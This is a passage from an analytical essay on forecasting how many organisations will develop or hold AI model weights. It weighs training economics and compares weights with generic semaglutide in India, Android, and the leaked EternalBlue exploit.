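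A similarity of 0.4 is probably too high, since tempting wrong answers attract people too. Raman and colleagues looked instead at which kinds of task each developer's best model was good at, after allowing for its overall strength and the difficulty of each category. Across all developers, these profiles were about as alike as randomly shuffled ones. Some developers did cluster, with Google and Meta stronger in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics, and some strengths persisted for years. The differences grew and then shrank over the period. These results are evidence that customers have a real choice between models, but weaker evidence about safety, because models with different strengths can still share a flaw.

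### Entrants and dropouts

The number of lineages changes when someone starts or stops training models from scratch, and free weights could influence both decisions. A newcomer can use them to build a product, teach its engineers by having them adapt a strong model, and earn revenue that might later pay for a training run. But free weights also give it a good reason not to train a model from scratch.

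Let A be what a company would earn from its own model over the model's life, B what it would earn by building on free weights, and F the cost of training. Training pays if A − B is greater than F. In another invented example, F is $300 million. Without free weights, B is zero and the company expects to earn $500 million from its own model, so it trains one. Once a rival publishes a model nearly as good, customers will pay less for the company's model and A falls to $350 million, while B rises to $150 million. A − B is now $200 million, which is less than F, so the company uses the free weights.

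A start-up with only $50 million could not have trained a model either way. If free weights let it earn $150 million a year, it can afford a training run after two years, but it still faces the same comparison. It will train its own model only if it has something that raises A, such as data that nobody else has. Cursor may have such data from the many programmers who use its tools. Free weights therefore mainly help newcomers that lack money but have an advantage of their own.

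Money has not been the main obstacle for the most promising AI developers. Goldstein and Salib point out that investors backed OpenAI and Anthropic even though Google had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when its researchers invented the design behind today's language models. A government or a rich company can also pay for training without first building a business on someone else's weights.

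Prices suggest that A has fallen for anyone selling a middling model. Du records that DeepSeek launched its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million tokens, 96 per cent less than the $15 OpenAI charged for o1. Du also finds that prices fell faster from May 2024, when DeepSeek released V2 at $0.14. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o that same month at a sixth of GPT-4's original price, so the timing doesn't show how much freely available weights contributed. INET reported in 2024 that some observers thought the leading companies were barely covering the cost of running their models. Goldstein and Salib argue that a company can charge monopoly prices only for capabilities that no open model has.

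Training has also become cheaper. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its V3 model cost just over $5 million, excluding research and earlier experiments, while GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Lower costs should lead to more lineages somewhat behind the frontier, but a newcomer would still be paying at least a small amount for something it could download.

Free weights may lead some companies to start developing their own models and others to stop. Mistral, which built its leaked model on Llama 2, has since trained far larger models from scratch, but it was already training a small model of its own at the time, so Llama 2 didn't turn it into a developer. Cursor is a better example of a user becoming a developer, but it hasn't finished its own model. The Chinese start-up 01.AI, which had trained its own Yi models, gave up training very large ones in early 2025 and began selling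 products built on DeepSeek's. Airbnb and most other companies that use free weights would never have trained a frontier model, so their use of free weights doesn't reduce the number of developers.

Nobody appears to have measured how often free weights lead developers to start or stop building models. Two things limit the loss of developers. Governments pay for national models for reasons besides profit, as South Korea does when it insists on training from scratch. Developers also produce the free models, so if too many gave up, new releases would become scarce, the existing weights would fall behind, and training would become worthwhile again.

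INET describes another force that could reduce the number of developers. A leading company could use its own AI to build its next model faster and pull away from the rest. A leaked copy would remove only part of that advantage, but if the effect becomes strong, copying might affect the number of developers more than it does now.

Hardware comparisons therefore systematically undercount the holders of AI model weights, but not the lineages. Copying a model does not change the number of lineages, though it could later raise or lower that number by leading developers to enter or drop out. Releases by trailing developers have probably raised the effective number of lineages, but a widely used copy of the leading model would lower it. The ease of copying weights is a good reason to raise a forecast of three holders based on chips and aircraft, but not a forecast of three lineages.

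## Products that cost much to develop and little to copy

Forecasters who find fabs and warheads poor guides to AI can look instead at medicines, phone operating systems and cyber tools, which are more like model weights because they cost far more to develop than to copy. Each case below has one originator and one design, but the number of companies or people who ended up with that design varies greatly.

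### Semaglutide in India

The Danish company Novo Nordisk developed semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug it sells as Ozempic and Wegovy. The drug's Indian patent expired on 20 March 2026. Hours earlier, the Indian firm Natco announced a generic version (a legal copy of the same molecule) for 1,290 rupees a month, compared with roughly 16,000 for the original, according to *how are indian companies making money* (Kashish, 2026), a stockbroker's newsletter that draws on companies' earnings calls.

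The number of sellers that followed depends on whether one counts companies or brands. Koul (2026), in *Semaglutide prices crash up to 90% as 15+ generics launch*, counted at least 16 generic versions within two days. Press reports put the number of companies at 40 to 50, but PharmaSource's *India Semaglutide Generics Price as Low as $8/Month* (2026), which relays a data vendor's tracking, could verify only 13, including Novo Nordisk. The counts of 16 versions and 13 companies can both be right, since many companies sell several brands. Kashish counts 13 companies with 26 brands by the end of the first week.

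Fewer companies make the drug than sell it. Five of the 13 companies PharmaSource lists sell another company's product under licence, and two of those five sell Novo Nordisk's. Kashish says that Lupin and Torrent both sell a pen made by Zydus, whose production lines supplied 57 per cent of generic sales in April. OneSource, a contract manufacturer, claims that its customers hold almost two-thirds of the generic market. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some companies must use both suppliers or sell products that OneSource didn't make. Most of the active ingredient comes from China.

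Generic copies made up 62 per cent of semaglutide units sold in April, the first full month after the patent expired, and 74 per cent in September, according to *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry* (Singh 2026). Total monthly sales rose from 114,000 units in February to 434,000 in September, so the copies mostly reached new patients.

Yet the leading drug of this kind in India is tirzepatide, a different molecule from the American company Eli Lilly. Financial Express' *New products drive 72% growth in GLP-1 market in Sep* (2026) reports that tirzepatide made up 57.5 per cent of September sales by value and semaglutide 39.4 per cent. Chemists could copy either drug, but they can legally sell only copies of semaglutide, because tirzepatide's Indian patent runs until at least 2030. Lilly and its Indian partner Cipla are therefore the only sellers of tirzepatide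 in India.

The two drugs also show how copies of a trailing product can spread use more evenly. Semaglutide sales were 0.48 billion rupees in February, and a Cipla executive quoted by Kashish put tirzepatide's at more than 1.3 billion a month around the turn of the year. Weighted by those sales, the effective number of molecules was about 1.65, which is approximate because the figures come from different months. By September, semaglutide sales had grown to 1.13 billion rupees and tirzepatide's to 1.66 billion, raising the effective number to about 1.93. Nobody had introduced a new molecule in between.

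A patent blocks copying for years and then expires on a known date. Model weights have no such protection in practice. LLaMA's weights, for example, leaked about a week after Meta announced the model. A patent also makes the design public, whereas AI companies rely on secrecy, so a closed model may never become legally available to copy.

The comparison between semaglutide and model weights is weakest in manufacturing. Semaglutide is a chain of 31 amino acids with a fatty attachment, and most Indian drugmakers cannot make it consistently at industrial scale. Outlook Business' *One Goal, 50 Brands* (2026) quotes an industry executive who says only a handful of companies can. Kashish finds perhaps three or four plants in the country able to fill the drug into injector cartridges under sterile conditions. Even at $200 a gram, the higher of the prices Kashish gives, the active ingredient in a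 weekly dose of 2.4 milligrams costs about 50 cents. The pen, sterile filling and quality control take much more effort than the ingredient.

A mistake at any of these stages can stop sales. Dr Reddy's launched generic semaglutide in Canada in 2026, but had to recall some of it because of an impurity and separately made a packaging and labelling error (Das, 2026, *Indian drugmakers take generic semaglutide battle to overseas markets*). The company also needs approval from each country's regulator, and had it in ten countries. By contrast, a downloaded copy of Kimi K2 contains no impurities, and its holder can move it to another country without making it again.

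Few Indian makers of generic drugs have become inventors of new ones. Kashish read the earnings calls of 27 listed Indian drug companies and names three that are developing their own next-generation products. Lupin is developing a version of semaglutide and a molecule from a Chinese partner, so only Sun Pharma and Mankind have new molecules of their own. Both molecules are in mid-stage trials and at least two years from sale. Making generics evidently hasn't stopped these firms from trying to invent drugs.

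### Android phones

Google gives away the source code of Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones. Bethell (2025), in *The CMA's designation of Google's mobile ecosystem*, counts 24,000 Android phone models from 1,300 manufacturers. Bethell is a Google executive and was objecting to tighter British regulation, so he had a reason to choose figures that make Android look open. The market is also more concentrated than the number of manufacturers suggests, since five of them made about three-quarters of the Android phones in use in the United Kingdom in 2024.

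There are far fewer mobile operating systems than phone makers. The CMA (2025), Britain's competition regulator, found that mobile device users in the UK use either Apple's platform or Google's and are unlikely to switch.

Anyone can take Android's code and modify it, but Google keeps much of its influence through services, as the CMA's *Overview of Google's agreements with OEMs and MNOs* explains. A manufacturer that wants to call its phone an Android phone must keep it compatible with a baseline version, and one that wants the Play Store, Gmail, Maps and YouTube must sign a further agreement and pay a fee for each device. Google then pays manufacturers to feature its search and browser apps prominently. The CMA examined payments to five manufacturers, and all five got back at least as much as they had paid in fees, plus a share of revenue. The CMA concluded that these incentives make it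 harder for a rival platform to enter or grow.

American sanctions cut the Chinese company Huawei off from Google's apps in 2019. It could still use Android's code, but without those apps its phone sales outside China collapsed. In 2024 it released a version of its own system, HarmonyOS, that no longer runs Android apps. Huawei is a rare holder that became an originator, and it had a huge home market and a strong reason not to depend on American software.

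Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that open-weight models give their holders even less independence than open-source software does. Programmers can fork open-source code, or take it in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the core of its operating systems partly on code from the University of California, Berkeley. A model's weights come without the training data, so a holder can adjust the model but cannot retrain it from scratch or freely redesign it. Nobel and colleagues say that no outside engineer, however brilliant, could have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3.

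They are right that weights are harder to build on than source code, but they overstate the difference. Cursor's Composer shows that a company with its own data can improve a downloaded model substantially. Someone who has the weights can also change part of the model's design, as Zhu and colleagues did when they widened a block of a Llama model. Still, Cursor is training its next, much larger model from scratch.

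Nobel and colleagues also point to Chromium, Google's open-source browser project. Brave and Microsoft's Edge are both built on it, which gives Google great influence over how the web develops, even among its competitors. Nobel and colleagues expect something similar in AI, with a few giants making the base models and many client companies taking the risks of turning them into products. A few companies can remain the originators of models that many others hold, even without secrecy. Licences can reinforce this pattern, as with Llama 3.2, whose licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission.

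Phone software needs little computing power, so it is a poor guide to who can use an AI model. A phone buyer also buys the processor that runs Android, so the manufacturer can give away another copy without owning a data centre. A company that offers Kimi K2 to the public has to supply the chips for every answer or pay someone else to do so. Google also has leverage over phone manufacturers through Android's services. Moonshot lacks this leverage because a downloaded model doesn't need the developer's app store.

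### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is a Windows exploit, meaning a method of using a software flaw to break into a computer. Microsoft and most security researchers attribute it to the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, which reportedly used it in secret for about five years. In April 2017 a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers published it online.

In May, hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June, others used it in NotPetya, which destroyed data and caused damage that American officials estimated at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. At least three governments, as well as criminals, had therefore used one developer's tool. Nobody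 can count the people who hold a copy, because anyone could download it.

Some may have had a version before the leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used related NSA tools at least a year before it, perhaps after reconstructing them from an attack the group had observed. Each time a spy agency uses an exploit, it exposes the exploit to its victims. A government that runs a stolen AI model on its own computers exposes only the results, so secret copies of models should be harder to discover.

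Patching limited the damage from EternalBlue more than it limited copying of the exploit. Microsoft had released a fix in March, a month before the leak, and WannaCry succeeded in May because many organisations hadn't installed it. Once a computer had the fix, no copy of the exploit worked against it.

Nothing a defender installs can disable a model in this way. Fixing a flaw that a model found stops attacks on that flaw, but the model can still look for others, write programs or answer questions. Copied weights lose value gradually as better models appear, whereas an exploit can lose nearly all its value against a particular target in a day.

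Exploits are also of little use for forecasting how many AI developers there will be. Brokers have advertised prices of up to a few million dollars for the most valuable ones, far less than a frontier training run costs, and many governments and private companies can afford to develop them. EternalBlue is therefore cheap to copy, like model weights, but it lacks the high development cost that is supposed to keep the number of AI developers small.

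### One class for developers and another for holders

These cases suggest a compromise in which forecasters use physical industries to predict how many actors will develop models, and easily copied products to predict how many will hold the weights. The table gives the counts available for these forecasts.

| Product | Originators | Holders or sellers | Distinct designs | Leading designs in the same market |
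|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide in India | 1 | 13 companies, March 2026 | 1 molecule | 2 molecules |
| Android | 1 | 1,300 phone manufacturers | 1 code base | 2 platforms in the UK |
| EternalBlue | 1 | Unknown | 1 exploit | No useful count |

The choice of comparison hardly changes the forecast for developers, since physical industries suggest between two and nine and the last column of the table suggests two. A high development cost can keep the number of leading designs small whether or not copies are cheap. However, the low figure for medicines covers only one kind of drug in one country. Dozens of companies originate drugs across all medicines, just as more AI developers qualify when the threshold is lower.

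The forecast number of holders varies far more. PharmaSource counts 15 companies selling semaglutide or tirzepatide in India. The two drugs have two originators, so there are 7.5 sellers per originator, and the same ratio for three AI developers gives about 22 holders. Android's 1,300 manufacturers plus Apple, also for two originators, come to about 650 per originator, which gives about 1,950 holders. The second forecast is almost ninety times the first, although both products are supposed to belong to the same class. The medicine forecast is much closer to the 14 holders that the same calculation gives for stealth fighters, which nobody can copy cheaply.

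Even these ratios depend on whom the forecaster counts. Leaving out the Indian companies that sell under licence reduces the 15 to nine and the forecast to 13 or 14. Every Android phone also contains a working copy of the system, and Google said in 2021 that more than three billion Android devices were in use. Counting manufacturers instead of phones assumes that a holder must be an organisation able to do something substantial with its copy.

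One objection is that choosing a reference class for each quantity lets forecasters pick the answer. Someone who wants to warn about the spread of AI can choose Android, and someone who wants to reassure can choose medicines. Both choices are defensible because every product resembles model weights in some respects and differs in others. The outside view is supposed to reduce this discretion. Forecasters in late 2026 also know roughly how many developers there are and how widely open models have spread, so they can search for a class that matches what they already believe.

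The objection doesn't rule out using two classes, because the numbers of developers and holders have different causes. The number of developers depends mainly on what a new model costs and earns, and the number of holders mainly on whether weights get out and what it costs to run them. Similarly, a planner could reasonably use one set of past projects to forecast a railway's cost and another to forecast its passenger numbers.

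A forecaster can limit the discretion by fixing the rule for matching cases before looking at the counts. A rule for forecasting the number of holders might match cases on whether outsiders can legally or practically obtain the design, and on how much each copy costs to make and run. The forecaster should then test the rule on cases that weren't used to write it. Tirzepatide is a modest test. It is as copyable in principle as semaglutide, but outsiders may not sell it, so the rule would predict few sellers, and there are two. By the same rule, forecasters should expect few holders of closed models, unless someone steals or leaks them, and many more holders of published ones.

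But none of the three products closely matches model weights on access, copying cost and running cost together, because semaglutide is expensive to manufacture, and Android and EternalBlue are cheap to run. For published models, a forecaster can do better by estimating the number of holders directly from download counts and the number of organisations with enough chips. No such data exist for closed models, so those forecasts have to rely more on comparison with other products. If the weights get out, the forecast needs a range wide enough to include both the semaglutide and Android figures.
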